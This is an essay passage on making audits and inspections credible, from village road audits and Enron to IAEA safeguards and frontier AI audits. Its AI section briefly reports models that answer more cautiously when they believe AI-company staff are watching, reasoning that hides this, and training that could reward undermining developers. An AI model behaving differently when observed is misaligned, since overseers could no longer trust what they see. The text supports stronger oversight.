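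A commitment to inspect is hard to keep when it deters abuse, because every inspection then finds nothing and a legislature that wants to save money can point to years of clean reports. A law that fixes the inspection rate makes the commitment more credible. But outsiders can't easily verify random inspections, because an overseer that skipped one can claim that the case wasn't drawn. Ahmadzadeh (2026) studied a related model in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* and found that a principal who can fully commit will inspect some agents at random, while one with limited commitment does best with fixed rules about whom to inspect. Holding the draw in public is one way to make random inspection believable.

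A fixed number of visits causes a different problem if the power holder can count them. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), Bernhard von Stengel analysed an inspector who has fewer visits than there are periods to cover and can catch only a violation in progress. Suppose the overseer has one visit a year, the power holder can commit a violation in any quarter, and the gain and penalty are again 10 and 40. Von Stengel's formula then gives a one in eight chance of a visit in each of the first three quarters and a five in eight chance in the last. The overseer tends to save its visit because, once it is over, the power holder can commit a violation without being caught.

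If the overseer commits to this schedule, the power holder behaves until the visit happens. In three years out of eight the visit comes before the last quarter, and abuse follows. This happens even though one visit in four quarters is a 25 percent rate, above the 20 percent that the basic condition requires. A separate draw every quarter, with slightly more than a 20 percent chance of a visit each time, would remove the safe period. It would also need fewer visits on average, a little over 0.8 a year, although the overseer would need enough money to pay for four in an unlucky year.

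### What happened when governments audited more

*Monitoring Corruption* (Benjamin Olken, 2007) tested the effect of a higher inspection rate in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with government money. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its normal annual budget. Villages ordinarily had about a 4 percent chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency. Olken randomly selected areas containing 283 of the villages, and the study's staff told those villages before construction began that an audit was certain. The other 325 kept the usual odds. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

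Olken's team measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. It also built four short roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody is stealing.

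In villages with the usual odds of an audit, 27.7 percent of spending was missing. In villages that expected an audit with certainty, the figure was 19.2 percent, about 30 percent less. The estimate is fairly imprecise, and one analysis of the road spending found a fall of 4.8 percentage points instead of 8.5. When Olken included drains, walls and other works built alongside the roads, the fall was about 9 points under every method. The threat of an audit probably caused most of the effect, since villages that auditors had visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first visit.

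A 25-fold increase in the inspection rate reduced the missing money by less than a third. Much of the reason is that officials still faced little chance of being caught stealing and punished. Auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or a purchase without written bids. Such findings might embarrass an official but could not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Olken found the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. In those villages, an estimated 6 percent or so of spending was missing when an audit was certain.

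Some officials also seem to have found other ways to benefit. The auditors did not check who worked on the roads. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head were about 14 points more likely. Olken acknowledged that officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. But the audits did not measurably increase hiring of villagers with many social connections, whom officials might have trusted for the same reason. This suggests favouritism but does not prove it.

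Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. He sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40 percent. Missing spending fell only slightly overall, and the drop could have been due to chance. Theft of wages did fall, probably because workers came to defend their own pay. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the comments were more favourable, probably because the heads had given the forms to supporters of the project.

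In 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending teams of auditors to check how they had spent federal money. By February 2015, it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, some of which had been drawn more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) uses audits from between 2006 and 2013 to compare municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. The lottery had determined which group each municipality was in, and auditors examined both groups in the same way.

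Auditors found about 8 percent fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. Mismanagement did not fall measurably. The 8 percent measures only the additional effect of having been through an audit, because every mayor in the comparison already faced the lottery. Avis and colleagues think the experience taught mayors to take the risk more seriously. Mayors also seem to have learned from their neighbours. Where a municipality had a local AM radio station, each audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced its corruption by about 7.5 percent. Without local media, neighbouring audits had no detectable effect. Deterrence therefore depends on what power holders believe about their chances of punishment, so a secret audit programme would lose much of its deterrent effect.

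An earlier audit also made later legal action, meaning a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor, about 20 percent more likely. Avis and colleagues estimated that fear of legal action accounts for 72 percent of the fall in corruption, with voters' choices playing a smaller part. In their simulation, increasing legal penalties by 10 percent reduced corruption by nearly 10 percent. Their model holds the chance of an audit fixed when the penalty changes, so this result does not contradict Tsebelis. A lottery comes close to fixing that chance in practice, since auditors cannot cut back their visits when mayors start to behave.

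Brazil's commitment was incomplete, however. The number of lotteries depended on the federal budget and varied from one to seven a year. A municipality that had just been audited was also exempt from the next several draws, which gave its mayor the kind of safe period that von Stengel's model predicts an offender will use. The auditors reduced this problem by examining the previous three or four years of spending, so a theft committed during the safe period could still be punished later, though not interrupted.

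The comptroller's office also experimented with the audit rate. According to Avis and colleagues, it told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Zamboni and Litschig found that raising the audit risk by about 20 percentage points in this way reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20 percent. In Olken's study, raising the risk by 96 points reduced missing spending by about 30 percent. The two studies measured different things in different countries, but their results are consistent with Olken's suggestion that an audit rate of 25 or 50 percent might achieve most of what a rate of 100 percent does.

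### Why the effect faded in Puerto Rico

The comptroller of Puerto Rico audits the island's 78 municipalities in a fixed order that dates from the 1950s. Some reports therefore come out shortly before an election and others shortly after, regardless of the mayor's conduct. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) compares these two groups using audits from 1987 to 2005. Corruption was roughly two-thirds lower where the report came out before the election. By the next round of audits the difference had disappeared, although mayors in the municipalities with pre-election reports won re-election more often.

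Bobonis and colleagues concluded that the audits helped voters choose politicians who were responsive but corruptible. These mayors behaved well while a report could affect their re-election. Afterwards, their good reputation let them steal more before voters would turn against them. A clean report can thus make later abuse easier if the public treats it as evidence of good character.

In Brazil, by contrast, an earlier audit was followed by less corruption. Avis and colleagues note that Brazilian mayors could not anticipate the audits, while the order in Puerto Rico was predictable. That may explain the difference, but the studies also made different comparisons. The Brazilian study compared municipalities that had an earlier audit with others that did not, whereas every Puerto Rican municipality was audited and only the timing varied. Bobonis and colleagues recommended publishing results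 shortly before elections and running audit programmes long term. Olken's experiment lasted about a year, so it does not show how long its effect would have lasted. He warned that officials who meet the same auditors repeatedly may find it easier to bribe them.

### From village roads to very large powers

These studies are good evidence that audits change the behaviour of people tempted to steal, even where corruption is common. They also support the view that deterrence depends on the product of inspection, detection and sanction. Audits of a national government or a large AI company would probably have the same problems that weakened these audits, such as evidence that proves only sloppy paperwork, or a shift towards conduct that the auditors do not check.

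But the officials in all three places were weak compared with their auditors. An Indonesian village head could not abolish the national audit agency, and a Brazilian mayor could not dismiss the federal police. The possible gains were also modest. Stealing part of a road budget does not make a village head rich enough to ignore the courts, so an election defeat or a prison term could easily outweigh the gain. A group that could take permanent control of a country has a far larger G and may be able to reduce F to nothing. None of the experiments tested how people behave under those conditions.

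An average reduction is also worth much less when a single abuse is catastrophic. Cutting theft by 30 percent across hundreds of villages saves a lot of money. But suppose a safeguard reduced the yearly chance of a coup by the same proportion, from 10 percent to 7 percent. The chance of at least one coup in 20 years would fall only from about 88 percent to about 77 percent. An experiment on hundreds of officials also measures their average response, but a country has one government at a time, and its leader may value power far more than most people do or believe that seizing it is a duty.

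The field evidence is more relevant to the preparations for a large abuse than to the abuse itself. Someone planning to take over a state may first have to divert money, hire loyal staff outside the normal procedure and falsify records. These steps are closer in size to the thefts in the studies, and each gives an overseer another opportunity to intervene. Von Stengel gives the example of a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last is the most valuable, because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. If an overseer has an independent 30 percent chance of catching each of five necessary steps in time, the offender completes all five only about 17 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if one step is enough.

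The chances of detection at each step will often not be independent, since an offender who deceives or removes the overseer at the first step no longer faces it at the other four. The early steps are also the hardest to recognise. A missing receipt or an irregular appointment usually has an innocent explanation, and an overseer that halted a government's work over each one would soon lose support.

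## Who should choose, pay and be able to dismiss the auditor?

Inspection deters abuse only if the auditor reports what it finds, and an auditor that depends on the power holder for its income has a reason not to. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a company and expects to keep the work for ten years. If a critical report has a 50 percent chance of making the company change auditors, honesty costs the auditor $1 million on average (half of $2 million). If a false report has only a 2 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty for filing one would have to exceed $50 million to make honesty more profitable.

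A power holder can make an auditor dependent in six ways:

- Appointment: a company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, so auditors win new clients through a reputation for leniency.
- Pay: the company can make the fee depend on the result, or pay so little that the auditor cannot afford to inspect properly.
- Repeat business: the longer an auditor hopes to keep a client, the more it loses by offending it.
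- Later employment: someone who audits a company today may hope for a better-paid job there next year, even if the audit firm itself has nothing to gain.
- Budget: a government can weaken a public audit office by cutting its funds, without disputing any of its findings.
- Dismissal: a power holder that can remove an auditor at will can stop an investigation before the report appears, and the next auditor will know why the post became vacant.

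### Biased auditors who believe they are honest

These pressures can affect even honest auditors. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that unconscious bias distorts more audits than deliberate fraud does. People accept evidence for a conclusion they like more readily than evidence against it. Accountants have plenty of room to do this because many accounting rules require judgment, for example about how much of a debt a customer will repay.

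In one experiment, volunteers read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. Researchers then asked them to estimate the company's value impartially and offered a reward for accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30 percent higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. In another experiment, 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 percent more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside party.

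These exercises used imaginary clients, so they do not show how large the bias is in real audits. But merely imagining a client changed the auditors' judgment, even though no client was paying them or could dismiss them. Threatening punishment does little against a bias that people do not notice in themselves, so Bazerman and his colleagues wanted to remove its causes. They proposed fixed contracts that a client could neither end early nor renew, and a ban on auditors taking jobs with clients.

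### Polluters and their auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies lose control over their auditors. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to file a yearly environmental audit with the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure the pollution in its wastewater and boiler smoke.

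*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system with formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reporting. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported. The three-year limit probably helped little, because an auditor known for leniency could move on to another plant.

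The study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. For about half of the plants, which they picked at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
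- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the team also ran back-checks at some of the plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit in the old system and about 5 percent in the reformed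 one.

Six months after the last audits, the plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution, and a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because only the worst polluters cleaned up. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, which the worst polluters had most reason to fear once reports were honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

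The experiment cannot show which reform produced the results, because random assignment, payment from a central fund, the higher fee and the back-checks all began together. Only the accuracy bonus came later. Reported pollution jumped just as it started, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for it. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms support one another. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and do no more work. Without random assignment, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

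Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the reform did not work by attracting more honest auditors. This also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, as it is when an auditor invents a reading without visiting the chimney. But the results cannot show that rewarding accuracy cures unconscious bias, because the reform also removed the auditor's tie to the client.

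Around 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and the reform did not change that. The experiment was also too short to show whether the back-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors. It is still the best available evidence that companies' control over their auditors corrupts reports and that a regulator can largely correct this.

### Enron and the rules that followed

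A large accounting firm with a reputation to protect is not necessarily a safer choice than a small environmental auditor. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had audited the American energy company Enron since the 1980s. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, such as consulting. Meanwhile, Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran.

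In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive but thought it could end up paying them $100 million a year in fees, and they kept it. When Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron work. That November, Enron admitted it had overstated its profits over four years by almost $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had collapsed.

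Enron's fees were well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole appeared not to depend on them. The Houston partners who handled Enron's account depended on them far more. A rule that caps one client's share of an audit firm's income can miss such dependence among individual partners.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the power to hire a company's auditor from its managers to a committee of independent directors, and it created a regulator, the PCAOB, to inspect audit firms. It banned auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and various other services. The partner in charge of an audit had to hand over the role after five years. If one of a firm's auditors left to become a client's finance chief or take a similar post, the firm had to wait a year before auditing that client again.

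The company still paid its auditor and could keep the same firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator had argued for compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it. The European Union did in 2014, with a default limit of ten years that member states can extend. Rotation gives an auditor less to lose by offending a client, though some expertise is lost when the firm changes.

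### Firing public watchdogs

Public auditors do not compete for clients, so a government that wants to influence them has to use appointments, budgets and dismissals. Events in the United States since January 2025 show how far legal protection against dismissal can fail.

Inspectors general audit spending and investigate misconduct inside US federal departments. The president may remove them, but Law & Crime reported that a 2022 amendment requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons". On 24 January 2025, President Trump fired 17 of them in identical two-sentence emails, giving "changing priorities" as the reason. All but two cabinet agencies lost their inspectors general, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Trump soon nominated successors, including Anthony D'Esposito,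 a former Republican congressman, for the Department of Labor.

Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that the law only entitled them to another 30 days in office, after which he could remove them properly, and that losing those days was "not irreparable harm" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the case was still going in July 2026, when Reyes told both sides to prepare for a ruling without a trial. The officials had also asked for back pay, which is now the most they can realistically expect.

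The rule requiring a president to give notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general could have given Congress time to object and the inspector general time to finish a report. But it is a weak deterrent, because a president who ignores it gets rid of the official immediately and risks at most a bill for back pay.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines whether US counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. In January 2025, the White House told members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten to resign within two days or be fired. Both refused, and Trump fired them. The board no longer had a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act officially. LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that this was the purpose of the firings.

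District Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement in May 2025. He held that Congress had protected the board's members from removal by making the board independent, although the law does not mention removal. The appeals court suspended his order in July because it thought only a clear statement in the law could limit the president's power to remove them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* shows the appeal still on hold in January 2026 until the Supreme Court decides a related case. Walton's order would have let Felten stay only until that month anyway, because his term had run out. LeBlanc's term lasts until January 2028.

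The related case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. By law, the president could remove her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired her in March 2025 for not sharing his priorities. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to him.

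The commission writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The court did not decide whether officials who only investigate can be protected from dismissal, and it accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. An overseer that only investigates and reports to Congress may therefore keep its protection, while one inside the executive branch that can also punish people probably cannot. LeBlanc could argue that his board only investigates and reports to Congress, but he would still have to persuade the appeals court that Congress protected its members from dismissal.

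The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions without cause. It suggests that Congress could respond with quorum rules, because the Senate could then stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm new members. Such a rule would be dangerous for a body that oversees the president, because the president could stop it from acting by firing enough members to leave it without a quorum, as the privacy board shows.

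There are exceptions. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the court sided with a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whom Trump had tried to fire. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case.

The law on dismissing lower-ranking officials, who do most of the work in any audit office, is still unsettled. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) considered the case of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had dismissed by email, citing the president's constitutional powers. *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (Wagner, 2026) reports that Furman ruled in October that such firings are unlawful. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of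 immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge to pursue a similar challenge in early December. Higher courts may yet disagree with both rulings.

### The democratic case for dismissal

The majority in *Slaughter* defended the power to dismiss officials as a democratic safeguard. Voters can remove a president, and a president can remove officials who govern badly. Without that power, it argued, voters who dislike what an agency does have nobody to hold responsible. When presidents have it, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that officials whom the president cannot dismiss are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress.

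This argument is strong for an agency that can fine companies and write rules for a whole economy. It is much weaker for auditors, who decide little themselves and whose reports help voters judge the president. A president who can fire the people investigating him controls part of the evidence about his own conduct. Voters can punish him for the firing, but only without knowing what the investigation would have found.

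An auditor with a secure job may still be lazy or partisan, or may harass a government with investigations that lead nowhere. Somebody must be able to remove such an auditor, but the power holder should not be able to do it alone. A court could remove the auditor after a hearing on specified misconduct, or a legislature could do it by a two-thirds vote. Roberts's warning about dependence on the legislature applies to removal by vote, and it matters most when one party controls both the legislature and the executive.

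National audit offices have proposed similar safeguards through their international association, INTOSAI. Its 1977 Lima Declaration concedes that an audit office cannot be absolutely independent, since it is part of the state. The declaration asks countries to guarantee the office's independence in the constitution, which should also set out how its members can be removed, and to have a supreme court protect it. It also calls for the office to be able to request money directly from the body that decides the national budget, so that the ministry it audits cannot reduce the request first.

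The Mexico Declaration of 2007 added detail in eight principles. One is that heads of audit offices should have long, fixed terms and legal immunity for their normal work, and should be appointed and removed through a process independent of the executive. The other seven cover a legal basis for the office, a broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, the duty to report, freedom to decide what to publish and when, follow-up on recommendations, and control over the office's own staff and money.

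US inspectors general fall well short of this standard because the president appoints and removes them. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, comes closer, with a single 15-year term that only Congress can end early. Neither declaration is binding, and constitutional guarantees protect an auditor only where the government obeys the courts.

### Who could pay AI auditors?

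AI companies usually decide which outsiders may examine their systems, under contracts that the public rarely sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the companies can also substantially influence when an examination happens, what it covers and what becomes public. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. These periods could reduce the number of auditors in a field that already has few experts, since someone who must wait a year between jobs may choose never to become an auditor.

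Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, and so have a stake in how the market for assessments develops. Some assessors have already acted on the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, refuses payment from the companies for its evaluations. Few organisations can afford to do that without donors, who may have their own views about AI companies.

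One alternative is a pooled levy, under which all large AI developers pay into a fund and a separate body pays the auditors. No developer could then use the fee to reward a favourable report or punish a critical one. The levy would have to be compulsory, because companies with something to hide would be the most likely to leave a voluntary scheme. Because a handful of companies would supply nearly all the money, they could easily lobby together for a smaller fund. Whoever runs the fund would also become a target for capture.

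Random assignment would stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, but it works best when there are many competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three firms could audit the most advanced AI systems, each developer would be assigned any given firm about one year in three and could cultivate good relations with all of them. Yearly draws would also waste much of what each auditor had learned and expose a company's secrets to more people. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of several years for complex audits, which would reduce both problems but give the auditor and the company more time to become close.

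An insurer that must pay for accidents has its own reason to want an accurate audit, but it cares only about the losses it covers. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and an accident does $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1 percent of the cost and will decide how much to spend on inspection based on that share. Insurance also seldom covers deliberate wrongdoing, so an insurer would have little interest in whether a company's leaders were using AI to seize power. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks altogether.

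Governments could instead pay for audits out of taxes. This would end the auditor's financial dependence on the company and let audits cover dangers that no insurer would pay for. But public bodies struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. A publicly funded auditor could also face budget cuts and dismissals like those in Washington. This risk is especially serious when the government is the AI company's customer or partner and shares its interest in a clean report.

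A levy could be combined with random assignment, as in Gujarat, but a flat fee would still reward the auditor that does the least work, so somebody would have to repeat a sample of the audits. In Gujarat, engineers could return ten days later and measure the smoke from the same boiler. An AI company may have changed its model by then, so a fair repeat audit would require it to preserve the exact version the first auditor examined and the records that auditor used.

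## What must an auditor be able to see and understand?

An independent auditor can still give a guilty power holder a clean report if the auditor never looks where the evidence is. Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with this problem, because some of the governments they inspect have had strong reasons to hide things from them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material to the agency. Each plant keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium it holds. Inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing containers and measuring samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened or moved the material. As in a financial audit, the inspectors test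 accounts that the government has given them.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had ratified the treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. The inspectors uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the inspectors had been visiting.

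The earlier reports had been largely accurate about the material Iraq had declared, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about Iraq as a whole. The agency could ask for special inspections elsewhere under its agreement with Iraq, but it had never used that power to search for hidden plants and had little information about where to look.

In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which each country can choose to accept. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including their uranium mines and the factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They may also wipe surfaces and test the dust, because enrichment leaves particles that are very hard to clean away. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe how the agency later moved towards assessing a country's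 nuclear activities as a whole instead of plant by plant.

### How much, and how soon

Even with wider access, inspectors need to know how hard to look. One of the two measures the IAEA uses for this is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", in the glossary definition quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture.

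The other measure is the timeliness goal, which sets how quickly inspectors should detect that such an amount has gone missing. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency bases this goal on the time a country would need to turn the material into bomb components. The agency assumes that the country has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and made every other part of the bomb. The goal is one month for unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. According to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the agency has in practice given more weight to the quantity goal.

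Iraq had tried to exploit the time between inspectors' visits. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to seize the highly enriched reactor fuel they were monitoring and make a bomb from it. The Gulf War interrupted the attempt.

By the same two measures, the present position in Iran is bad. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had not let inspectors back into them. In the last quarter, inspectors inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the IAEA has never been able to inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment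 plant, its report says*, 2026).

Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, about ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location. The timeliness goal for such material is one month, and the gap in verification is now about 17 months. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, reports the reply of Iran's ambassador to the agency, who said that the bombing had disrupted the monitoring, so holding Iran responsible blames the victim. Whoever is to blame, outsiders know how much material is unaccounted for and for how long.

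No auditor of AI companies has a comparable standard. The nearest equivalent to a significant quantity is a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. But the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year, so this threshold goes out of date, unlike one based on the physics of plutonium.

### What there is to examine in an AI company

Evidence about an AI company's conduct lies in many places, and access to each can expose different false claims.

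| What the auditor examines | Example of a claim that this could disprove |
|---|---|
| The public product | "Our chatbot refuses to help plan cyberattacks." |
| Unreleased versions, with safety filters off | "The model could do little harm even if the filters failed." |
| The model's internals | "The model is doing its best on our safety tests." |
| Training data and code | "We did not train the model to favour anyone." |
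| Records of computer use | "We have trained no other large model this year." |
| Internal deployments | "We monitor every AI agent that our own staff use." |
| Board and safety records | "The board saw the safety team's objections before approving the release." |
| Staff | "Our engineers follow the written safety procedure." |

The public product is the easiest to examine, but its filters hide what the underlying model can do. Researchers distinguish three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, the auditor can only enter questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the numbers that make up the model (its weights) and the ability to train it further.

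*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need information and time as well as access to the model. An evaluator who knows how a company ran its own tests can look for what those tests left out. Evaluators often have very little time. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

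Even a careful audit of one model can mislead people about the company, much as accurate reports on Tuwaitha misled them about Iraq. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A company runs many versions of its models, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. The company may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool the day after the audit ends. Or it may protect its public service well but store the weights carelessly, so a thief could get the model without any of the filters.

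Some dangers also arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents that arose much earlier in development, such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes letting outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data, the signals that rewarded it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. An auditor could then test whether training had rewarded the model for undermining its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence, including that training did not reward such behavior.

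Documents are of little use to auditors without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors mainly need access to staff, and that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. Auditors also need records of ordinary use, because models answer somewhat more cautiously when they believe they are talking to an AI company's employees, as the research non-profit Transluce found in August 2026. Newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised such a person.

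Some companies have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous, employee-like access for these evaluators and detailed public reports at least every quarter. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company with agreed limits on their access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. However, Chiodo warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise the people they work beside.

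### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so readers need to know how far they can rely on a particular one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor could conclude | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to one system and selected documents | Standard tests found no dangerous abilities or glaring faults | Any deliberate concealment; anything outside that system |
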